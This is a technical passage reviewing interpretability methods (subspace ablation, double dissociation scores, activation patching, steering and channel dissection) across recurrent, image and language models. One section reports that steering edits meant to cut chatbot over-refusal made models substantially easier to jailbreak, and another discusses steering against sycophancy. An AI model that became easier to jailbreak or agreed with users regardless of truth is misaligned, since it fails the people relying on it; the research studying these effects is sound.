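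The step from rotations to general maps is the least intuitive. Take a layer of two neurons where feature $f_1$ lies along $(1, 0)$ and $f_2$ along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, only 45° away. Later layers can recover $f_1$ as $h_1 - h_2$ and $f_2$ as $\sqrt{2}\,h_2$. Zeroing $h_2$ erases $f_2$, but it also changes the reading of $f_1$ to $f_1 + f_2/\sqrt{2}$. No rotation avoids this kind of damage in both directions, because a rotation keeps its blocks at right angles and the features are not. The matrix

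$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & \sqrt{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $h$ into $(f_1, f_2)$, so one can zero either entry, apply $Q^{-1}$, and leave the other feature exactly as it was. Its condition number is about 2.4, compared with 1 for a rotation. If the features were only 1° apart, the number would be about 115, and small errors in $h$ would have large effects on $z$. The bound on the condition number therefore limits how nearly parallel two "separate" subspaces may be.

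Saha and colleagues train $Q$ in two ways. For recurrent networks, which have tasks with known answers, they train a linear readout on each block together with $Q$, minimising

$$E(r_A(z_A),\, t_A) + E(r_B(z_B),\, t_B) + \lambda\,R(Q),$$

where $E$ is the error on a task, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the readouts, $t_A$ and $t_B$ the correct outputs, and $R(Q)$ is a term, with weight $\lambda$, that keeps $Q$ within its level. This rewards each block for containing enough information to do its task. It does not penalise $z_A$ for containing information about task B as well, so separation is something the later ablation has to find out.

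Pretrained image and language models have no such pair of tasks, so there they use a contrastive loss. For each input $x_i$ they need a partner $x^+_{A,i}$ that matches it in A and differs in B, for example the same scene painted in another style. With $\text{sim}$ for similarity and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from distant ones, the loss for block A is

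$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x^+_{A,i}))/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i), z_A(x^-_j))/\tau)} ,$$

where the $x^-_j$ are non-matching inputs. It pulls partners together within the block and pushes everything else apart. The loss for block B is the same with the roles exchanged.

### Scoring a double dissociation

In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues then zero one block at every time step, map the result back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network carry on. The selective drop is the loss of accuracy on the task that the block is supposed to serve, and the collateral drop is the loss on the other task. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the selective drops from the two ablations and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the collateral drops, the double dissociation index is

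$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big).$$

Suppose the two ablations cause selective drops of 0.60 and 0.50 and collateral drops of 0.10 and 0.05. The index subtracts the larger collateral drop from the smaller selective drop, which gives 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Averaging would give 0.475. The index uses the worst cases because the claim is about separation in both directions, so a large effect on one task should not make up for a small effect on the other.

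Two properties of the index affect comparisons between networks. It cannot fall below zero, so it gives the same score to an ablation that has no effect and one that severely impairs both tasks. Its maximum also depends on the task. If a network is right 87% of the time on a two-way choice, its accuracy can fall by only about 0.37 before it reaches chance, so a DDI of 0.28 there is stronger than it looks.

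### What ablation found in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 of the earlier team's tasks, once with softplus and once with tanh, and both versions got above 95% on every task. They concentrated on two tasks that have little in common. "Anti" requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and "DM1" requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. To rank the neurons they used the earlier team's measure, the fractional task variance. For neuron $i$ it is

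$$\text{FTV}_i = \frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i) - \text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i) + \text{Var}_B(h_i)},$$

which is 1 for a neuron that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. With softplus, 74% of the neurons had a value beyond ±0.5. With tanh, 30% did, and most neurons varied to a similar degree in both tasks.

They also trained 10 tanh networks on a different problem, in which the network receives noisy motion and noisy colour inputs at once and a context signal determines which it should report. The table gives the DDI for each kind of network.

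| Recurrent network | Single neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

In the tanh network trained on 11 tasks, removing the neurons that looked most specialised harmed other tasks so much that the index was zero. Training a permutation to find a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. A rotation then recovered a clear double dissociation from the same activity. Looking only at individual neurons would have wrongly suggested that one cannot disable either task separately.

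The softplus score falls from 0.73 to 0.70 at the linear level, although a general linear map can do anything a rotation can. This is probably because training does not maximise the DDI. Saha and colleagues check the sum of the two selective drops every 100 epochs and keep the version of $Q$ with the largest sum, which does not include collateral damage.

The motion and colour networks needed a general map at every subspace size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions. Ablating the motion subspace cut motion accuracy from 87% to 51% (chance) and left colour accuracy at 84%. Ablating the colour subspace cut colour accuracy to 56% and left motion accuracy at 85%. Ablating the residual block reduced both to about 72%, so a substantial part of the network serves both decisions and belongs to neither module.

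These networks again show that being able to read a variable from an axis is little evidence that the network relies on that axis. A standard regression method found one axis that predicted the strength of the motion ($R^2 = 0.77$) and another, almost at right angles to it, that predicted the colour ($R^2 = 0.76$). Removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The high scores are for Anti and DM1, two tasks chosen because they share little. Saha and colleagues also paired DM1 with a version that inserts a delay between the stimuli, and with a version that adds a second input channel for the network to ignore. For these pairs, the DDI never exceeded 0.05 with softplus or 0.002 with tanh, even at the most favourable settings.

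A well-organised network can still score low here. If the delayed task consists of DM1 plus memory, anything that breaks DM1 should break the delayed task too, so a double dissociation is impossible. Driscoll and colleagues found that their networks reused the same memory mechanism, a ring of stable states that stores a direction, in several tasks. Lesioning one cluster of neurons in a softplus network hurt only the tasks with a delayed response. The modules there corresponded to steps shared by several tasks, and comparing whole tasks in pairs is a poor way to find such modules.

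The same caution applies to the LSTM in which Csordás and colleagues could not remove addition without ruining multiplication. LSTMs pass their state through a tanh, and a mask over individual weights would probably miss functions that separate only after a rotation.

### Image classifiers

Saha and colleagues tested the subspaces in image and language models by nearest-neighbour retrieval, checking whether the inputs closest to a given input within a subspace share the right property. They did not ablate a subspace in these models and measure what the model could still do, so only their experiments on recurrent networks provide causal evidence of separation.

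The image experiment separates content (which objects are where) from style (texture, colours and manner of painting). The researchers trained $Q$ on 800 photographs rendered in the styles of 800 paintings, and tested it on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. The content score is $(C_c - S_c)/C_c$, where $C_c$ is the accuracy of retrieving images with the same content using the content block, and $S_c$ is the accuracy using the style block. The score is zero if the two accuracies are equal, and one if retrieval with the style block never finds matching content. The style score is defined the same way. The table gives both scores for the ten nearest neighbours, with one model from each family. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, Swin and ViT are vision transformers, and DINO is a method for training without labels.

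| Model | Content, permutation | Content, general map | Style, permutation | Style, general map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Swin Base | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| ViT Base | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| DINO ViT Base | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

In every family except ResNet, single neurons separate content only a little, and a general map separates it much more. Rotations mostly fall in between. In Swin Base, for instance, a rotation scores 0.24 on content and 0.76 on style.

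Saha and colleagues describe ResNets as an exception on style, and suggest that these models encode style in a way that linear maps cannot easily separate. But the five ResNets are also an exception on content, where they score between 0.02 and 0.11 with a general map. Neither convolution nor residual connections can explain these low scores, because ConvNeXt has both and scores highly, as does VGG, which is also convolutional.

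The ResNet result may partly reflect the method, so it would be premature to conclude that ResNets are less modular. A general map can reproduce any permutation, yet in ResNet-50 the style score falls from 0.24 to 0.02 when the map becomes more flexible. The drop must come from a problem with training the map, with generalising to new images, or with the score, which becomes unstable when both blocks retrieve style badly. The researchers used one learning rate for the general maps of every model, and they report that their results are sensitive to it.

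Training matters as well as architecture. ViT Base and DINO ViT Base have nearly the same architecture, yet the permutation score for style is 0.02 in one and 0.39 in the other. That gap is larger than the one between VGG-16 and ConvNeXt Base.

Retrieval can also favour general maps over rotations because a general map can shrink unwanted information without removing it, which a rotation cannot do. Suppose the content block holds two numbers, $c$ for content and $0.01\,s$ for style. Nearest neighbours in this block will match in content because the style term hardly affects distances, but multiplying the second number by 100 recovers the style perfectly. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from rescaling rather than separation. Saha and colleagues found condition numbers of around 10,000 at some settings, though they also found good separation at much lower values. Ablation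 avoids this problem, since zeroing a block removes it whatever the scale of its entries.

Some evidence from outside the retrieval test suggests that the blocks are labelled roughly correctly. When an image combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the content block retrieves images by shape. In brain scans of people looking at photographs, the style block better predicts activity in early visual areas, while the content block better predicts activity in the higher areas involved in recognising objects. Neither result shows that a classifier would still recognise objects if someone deleted its style block.

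### Language models

In language models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning. They trained $Q$ on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and with a sentence of the same grammatical form but different words. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 70 paraphrases and 70 grammatical matches for each of 627 other sentences. They tested the syntax block by hiding one grammatical match among the 70 paraphrases and checking whether the block retrieved it, and tested the meaning block by hiding one paraphrase among the 70 grammatical matches. The scores again compare the two blocks over the ten nearest neighbours.

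| Model | Syntax: permutation | Rotation | General map | Meaning: permutation | Rotation | General map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

A rotation alone produces most of the separation here, so rescaling is a less likely explanation than it is for images. Separation in single neurons is weak in all three models and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL, the largest. But all three are transformers that predict the next token, so the comparison can't show whether a recurrent or mixture-of-experts model would differ. Paraphrases also often repeat the original's words, so a block that only tracked vocabulary would still score well on meaning.

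Syntax and meaning separate less cleanly when information is removed. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averages the vectors of sentences that share a syntactic structure or a meaning, then subtracts this average from the vectors of individual sentences. It finds that syntax and meaning are partly separable and are most prominent in sets of layers that only partly overlap. But subtracting the syntactic average also markedly affected measures of meaning. Under the DDI, this would count as collateral damage, which a retrieval test on unedited activations cannot detect.

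### Can a flexible map manufacture modules?

A flexible enough map can find any structure in a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interchange interventions, which copy part of a network's state from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They proved that if the map that picks out the part can be arbitrarily non-linear, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, their maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof does not apply to linear maps, so restricting $Q$ to matrices is an important safeguard, but a matrix with tens of thousands of trainable entries may still be too flexible.

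Saha and colleagues tested this in their 10 motion and colour networks. For each trained map, they generated 100 random maps with the same singular values, which stretched space by the same amounts but in random directions. They also retrained the maps five times per network with shuffled motion and colour targets.

| Map | Mean DDI |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true targets | 0.261 |
| Random, same singular values | 0.0009 |
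| Trained on shuffled targets | 0.010 |

No control map scored as high as the trained map in the same network. In Swin Base, shuffling the content and style labels also reduced the retrieval scores to about chance. The method correctly produced no double dissociation when the researchers tried to use it to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity, which is impossible because the content determines the identity.

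These controls are good evidence that flexibility alone does not create modules. However, shuffled targets give the readouts nothing to learn. A map trained on true targets might still find directions that carry the right information and change the right behaviour, even though the network uses different ones.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with interchange interventions. In their toy network, analysed further in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), an input $x$ produces the state $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The network uses only the third coordinate. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves out the third coordinate, yet copying the component along $v$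 from another input changes the output exactly as much as copying the whole state.

Ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing the component along $v$ turns the state into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes $-x + x = 0$. The function disappears even though the coordinate that carried it is unchanged. A linear readout can also recover $x$ perfectly from the component along $v$, so the training objective for the recurrent networks would not favor the true direction over this one.

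How often this happens depends on the training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared intervening along learned directions with copying in the whole state at the same place. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained with the usual loss moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole input, rather than to produce ever larger effects, removed most of the excess.

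By this standard the recurrent-network maps are fairly safe, because their readouts are fitted to the network's states and not to the effect of an intervention. However, keeping the version with the largest selective drops again slightly rewards large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only interchanges and warn that their numbers do not carry over to ablation. Their comparison would also be hard to apply to the motion result, because accuracy has already fallen to chance, so we cannot use it to tell whether the ablation pushed the output further than it should.

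Ablating coordinates one at a time shows that $v$ is a false direction in the toy network. Ablating either of the two coordinates that make up $v$ changes nothing, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is already zero. Ablating the third coordinate alone removes the output. A similar check on the motion and colour subspaces would separate the directions that vary during normal runs from those that merely influence the output. This would show whether the 0.28 reflects how the network itself separates motion from colour.

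## Measuring whether an intervention works

The double dissociation scores for recurrent networks came from setting blocks of coordinates to zero. That is only one way to disturb a network, and other operations answer slightly different questions. Write $a(x)$ for the value of a component on input $x$, where the component may be a neuron, a direction, an attention head's output or a whole layer. An ablation replaces $a(x)$ with a value that carries no information about $x$:

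$$\text{zero: } a(x) \leftarrow 0, \qquad \text{mean: } a(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a(x')], \qquad \text{resample: } a(x) \leftarrow a(x'),$$

where $x'$ is another input drawn at random. All three ask how well the network does without the component's information, but they can exaggerate the damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where the network loses information it needed, from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later layers. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU channel, which is off on many images, but an attention head's output may never come near it. The mean can be unnatural too. If a feature is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, its mean is 0, which never occurs.

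Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage comes from spoofing by searching for the constant that does the least damage. No constant carries information about $x$, so any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the smallest possible damage was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that circuits had to be larger to preserve performance under zero ablation. The share due to spoofing could easily differ between architectures, so a network that looks fragile under zero ablation may just handle zeros badly.

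### Patching and its linear approximation

Activation patching is another name for the interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component overwritten by its saved value. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris", the component's effect is

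$$I = \mathcal{L}(x \mid a \leftarrow a(x')) - \mathcal{L}(x).$$

This finds components that carry the difference between the two prompts. It misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as one that detects that the answer should be a place.

Each patch needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by assuming that the output changes in a straight line:

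$$\hat{I} = (a(x') - a(x))^\top\, \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(x).$$

The assumption can fail badly when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention weight is the logistic function $\sigma(s)$, and patching changes $s$ from 8 to −8. The weight falls from almost one to almost zero. But the slope at $s = 8$ is only about 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the change is about −0.005. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the computation after them. They also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either can hide a real effect.

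*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that for a change $\delta$ the leading error is $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$. Dividing the size of this error by $|\hat I|$ gives a reliability score, and a score near one means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the score is about 8, which clearly marks the estimate as unreliable. But adding the correction only changes the estimate from −0.005 to −0.05, so a $\delta$ this large needs to be split into several smaller steps, which the method also allows. The paper also finds that the error depends mainly on the rest of the network and is almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the component's own activation function. The approximation may therefore be more accurate in some architectures than in others, so comparisons between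 them should confirm their results with real patches.

### Steering, clamping and weight edits

Steering adds a scaled vector $v$ to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on examples with the desired property minus the average on examples without it. Steering tests whether adding $v$ can produce a behaviour, not whether the network normally uses $v$ to produce it.

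Clamping sets one SAE feature to a chosen value $c$. If $f_i(h)$ is the feature's current strength and $d_i$ its direction, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - f_i(h))\, d_i .$$

This is steering with a strength that depends on the input, and setting $c = 0$ ablates the feature. If the experimenter instead replaces $h$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the edit also removes whatever part of $h$ the SAE failed to reconstruct.

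A weight edit tests whether a lasting change to the network can alter the behaviour. It changes a matrix, $W \leftarrow W + \Delta W$, so the matrix's output on an input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. For the simplest edit, $\Delta W = u k^\top$, the change is $u\,(k \cdot x)$, which is zero only when $x$ is at right angles to $k$. If the layer stores features in superposition, many unrelated inputs will overlap slightly with $k$. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, warn that editing a matrix to change a fact may also affect other tasks that use the same matrix.

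### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can set a neuron to a value it naturally takes and still produce a combination of values that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre. They prove that some coordinate swaps produce points outside the natural region unless it is a rectangle aligned with the axes, or the equivalent in more dimensions. This resembles Dorrell and colleagues' finding about storage, since features that occur in every combination of values are easier both to store in separate neurons and to swap separately.

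Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate, as in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them.

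Distance from natural activations was a poor sign that an intervention's success depended on a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", Liu and Chen measured how often such a success lay farther from its nearest natural activation than a genuine success did. Chance was 50%, and the averages for different models and types of pathway were between 21% and 46%. A better test confined later neurons to the ranges they show in natural runs and measured how much of the decision disappeared. It scored between 82% and 100% when the pathway drove single neurons out of range, but between 39% and 70% in the three larger models when only the combination of values was unnatural.

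In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement. For that test, the researchers trained a direction to change the answer but kept it out of the most obvious subspace. All these models are transformers, so architecture alone does not determine how often this happens.

Some researchers try to keep edited activations similar to natural ones from the start. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales a steering vector to the length of the difference between the model's activations on two matched prompts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface where natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line.

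### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if disturbing it breaks the behaviour, which researchers test by patching its value from a corrupted prompt into a normal run. It is sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back, which they test by patching its normal value into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a component C that depends on A and B to show why the two tests can disagree.

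| Circuit | Corrupt A in a normal run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| C needs either A or B | No effect | Behaviour returns |

An architecture with more redundant components will thus look more robust in the first test, even if each component can do the job alone.

Removing a large enough part of any network will damage it. Li and Subramani therefore compare a circuit $S$ with a random set $R$ that has the same number of components of each type:

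$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R \text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})} .$$

A high value does not show that the circuit is specific to the task. The specificity gap measures this as the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing other tasks' circuits.

They measured this for six tasks in five language models. With circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. With circuits made of single MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A different method for finding the circuits gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. But the neuron circuits were less consistent across examples. In the median case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up 3.9% of the circuit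 for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. How modular these models look therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts removed.

### The parts of efficacy

A practical edit has to pass more tests than a double dissociation. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied edits that make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The target effect is the increase in helpful answers. For everything else they measure the change

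$$\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the original model, $\mathcal{M}'$ the edited one and $m$ a score. General specificity means that fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability survive. Control specificity means that the model still refuses harmful requests, and robust specificity means that it does so even when a user tries to trick it with a jailbreak. The methods they tested largely preserved general ability and refusal of plainly harmful requests, but made the models substantially easier to jailbreak. An experiment that stopped at the plain requests would have reported almost no collateral effect.

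The size of the effect also depends on the dose. Suppose a steering vector raises the score of next token $z$ by $m_z$ for each unit of strength $\alpha$, and the model turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Then

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\,(m_z - \bar m),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the $m$ values weighted by the current probabilities. As $\alpha$ grows, $\bar m$ rises towards the largest value, so most tokens eventually lose probability. For example, let three tokens start at 5%, 25% and 70%, with $m$ values of 2, 1 and 0. At $\alpha = 1$ the probabilities are about 21%, 39% and 40%, and at $\alpha = 3$ they are 78%, 19% and 3%. If the first two tokens both suit the desired topic, moderate steering favours both, while strong steering makes the model repeat the first.

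Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this rise and fall occurs in a simplified language model and support the theory with experiments on eleven real or small-scale models. The peak comes at different strengths in different contexts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds a similar pattern in whole responses. As strength increases, the desired trait first grows and then fades, while coherence only falls. If researchers test two architectures at the same strength, one may be below its peak and the other far past it.

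Averages over inputs can also mislead. This table uses invented numbers for how much each of two edits raises a target score on five inputs.

| Input (invented data) | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| 2 | +0.8 | +3.5 |
| 3 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| 5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Edit A works on all five inputs, while edit B backfires on three of them. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) calls such cases "anti-steerable" and chooses the steering strength for each prompt to make them rarer. Reporting the share of inputs on which an edit backfires, or a low percentile of its effect across inputs, reveals these failures.

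### Putting different methods on one scale

A strength of 5 means one thing for a probe and another for an SAE. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, therefore describe several methods in the same way. Each turns an activation $x$ into readable features, lets the experimenter change one, and produces an edited activation $\hat{x}'$. They measure the size of the edit as

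$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x}' - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} .$$

The logit lens multiplies an activation by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, so each feature is a token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens adds a learned linear map. Bhalla and colleagues had to build approximate inverses for both lenses to turn edited features back into activations. For probes and steering vectors, they added the vector to the activation.

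They tried to make four language models mention ten topics, such as coffee, chess or yoga, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. An edit succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens, and another language model rated the coherence of the text. The correlation between its ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. For edits of the same size, the two lenses usually succeeded most often. They reached success rates of about 50 to 60% while keeping the text about as coherent as without edits. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. In the three models where prompting was feasible, asking the model to mention the topic gave a better trade-off between success and coherence than any of these methods.

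The ranking partly reflects the task, because the experiment counted words and the lenses' features are words. The logit lens had no suitable feature for a harder goal, answering in French. Some of the SAEs' failures came from bad labels. For example, a feature labeled "coffee" sometimes responded to beans. A low score may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong feature, not that the model's features are inseparable.

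The lens and SAE edits also pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both worked. Even if the model uses a single direction for the topic, at most one of the edits can match it. Success is therefore weak evidence that an edit matches the model's own direction.

### Would an unrelated direction have done the same?

Equal edits in relative length can still have very different effects on the output. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match them by effect instead. They steer the model on neutral prompts and adjust the strength $c$ of each direction $v$ until the next-token probabilities have changed by a fixed amount, measured as a KL divergence of about 0.1. For small edits this divergence is

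$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 100 times larger for one direction than for another, it needs only a tenth of the strength.

They then asked whether a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, did better than random directions with the same divergence. In Qwen3-14B, the sycophancy direction raised the target score by 4.23 on average. They compared it with three sets of 320 control directions.

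| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole layer | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the eight main axes of variation | 3.84 | 0 |
| Built from the same examples, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 |

Fully random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the effect of the sycophancy direction. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so effects proportional to the size of the intervention should average out to zero. The 1.12 increase probably comes from disturbing the model at all, regardless of direction. Without this control, researchers would attribute that increase to the sycophancy direction.

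Fully random directions are a fairly weak control, because in a large layer they are almost perpendicular to the direction being tested. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the tested direction already had 73% of its effect. The random-sign control can produce directions that are too similar to the tested one. All four that beat it had similarities above 0.8 to it. This control therefore cannot determine how specific the tested direction is, and the result does not show that the direction's effect is unrelated to sycophancy.

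The average also does not show that at least seven of the 128 test items moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more. Luo and colleagues found that, in three of four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong but lowered it when the user was right. Steering seems to have made the models more likely to disagree with the user rather than more truthful.

### Comparing architectures fairly

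To attribute a difference in efficacy to architecture, researchers need models with similar training data and size that perform the task equally well. Suppose one model gets 90% on a two-way choice and another gets 60%, and an ablation reduces both to chance. The drops are 40 and 10 percentage points, although both models have lost all ability to do the task. Dividing the drops by the original accuracy, as in the necessity formula, still gives different scores, 44% and 17%. Dividing by the original accuracy above chance gives 100% for both, but this estimate is noisy for a model that starts close to chance, so it is better to choose models with similar accuracy beforehand.

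The intervention sites should also be equivalent across architectures. In Li and Subramani's experiments, moving from heads and MLPs to neurons raised the specificity gap from 0.7 to 29.4 points within the same models. Comparing transformer heads with single channels in a convolutional network could produce a gap that large just because the units differ. Sites also differ in how long an edit lasts, since a change to a recurrent state can affect many later tokens.

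Using the same multiplier in both models does not match the dose, because their activations can have different norms. If $v$ has length one and $\alpha = 10$, the edit is half the length of an activation with norm 20 but a twentieth the length of one with norm 200. The norm can differ even between models that compute the same function. Many transformers normalise the residual stream before each block and before the final output, so multiplying the embeddings and every block's output by ten leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. But the same $\alpha v$ is then only a tenth as large relative to the activations.

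Dividing by the activation norm fixes this example. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) sets the dose for each activation from that activation's projection onto the concept being replaced. Neither method accounts for how strongly later layers respond, so a comparison should also match the change in output on neutral inputs, as Luo and colleagues do, or report the whole dose-response curve. Each architecture needs its own random-direction controls at the same dose, because one architecture may be easier to disrupt than another regardless of the direction used.

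Without these conditions, one could easily draw the wrong conclusion from Luo and colleagues' results. The effect of their steering method on the model's preference between answers carried over to new fact-checking data in Qwen3-14B, but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, or in Gemma-3-27B, which has no experts. In a different test, steering away from toxic language beat all the controls in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. For each model, they tested one checkpoint and one layer per behaviour, so these differences could come from the training, the layer or the behaviour as easily as from the architecture.

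## Convolutional networks: what removing a channel does

A channel in a convolutional network is unusually easy to test, because zero is typically one of its ordinary values and researchers can overlay its activity on an image to see where it responds. Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2020 and used AlexNet, VGG and ResNet classifiers, which are small and old by current standards. They directly tested whether a channel's apparent meaning predicts the effect of removing it.

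### Labelling a channel by overlap

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found a way to label channels automatically. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each channel $k$ they find the threshold that its activations exceed at 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If concept $c$ occupies the region $L_c(x)$ in image $x$, the score is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union:

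$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

A channel counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest score.

This is a fairly lenient test. Suppose the channel's region covers 0.5% of the image area and beds cover 5%. If the whole region lies on beds, the score is only 0.5/5 = 0.1, so only about 42% of the region has to lie on beds for the score to pass 0.04. A "bed" channel may therefore respond just as strongly to other things. The method also ignores all activity below the activation threshold. Human raters approved the automatic labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer 71% of the time, compared with 91% for human-written labels.

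ResNet detected the most different concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But this ranking partly reflects width. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and removing its fully connected layers produced many more concepts at about the same accuracy. VGG had the highest share of channels that detect a distinct concept.

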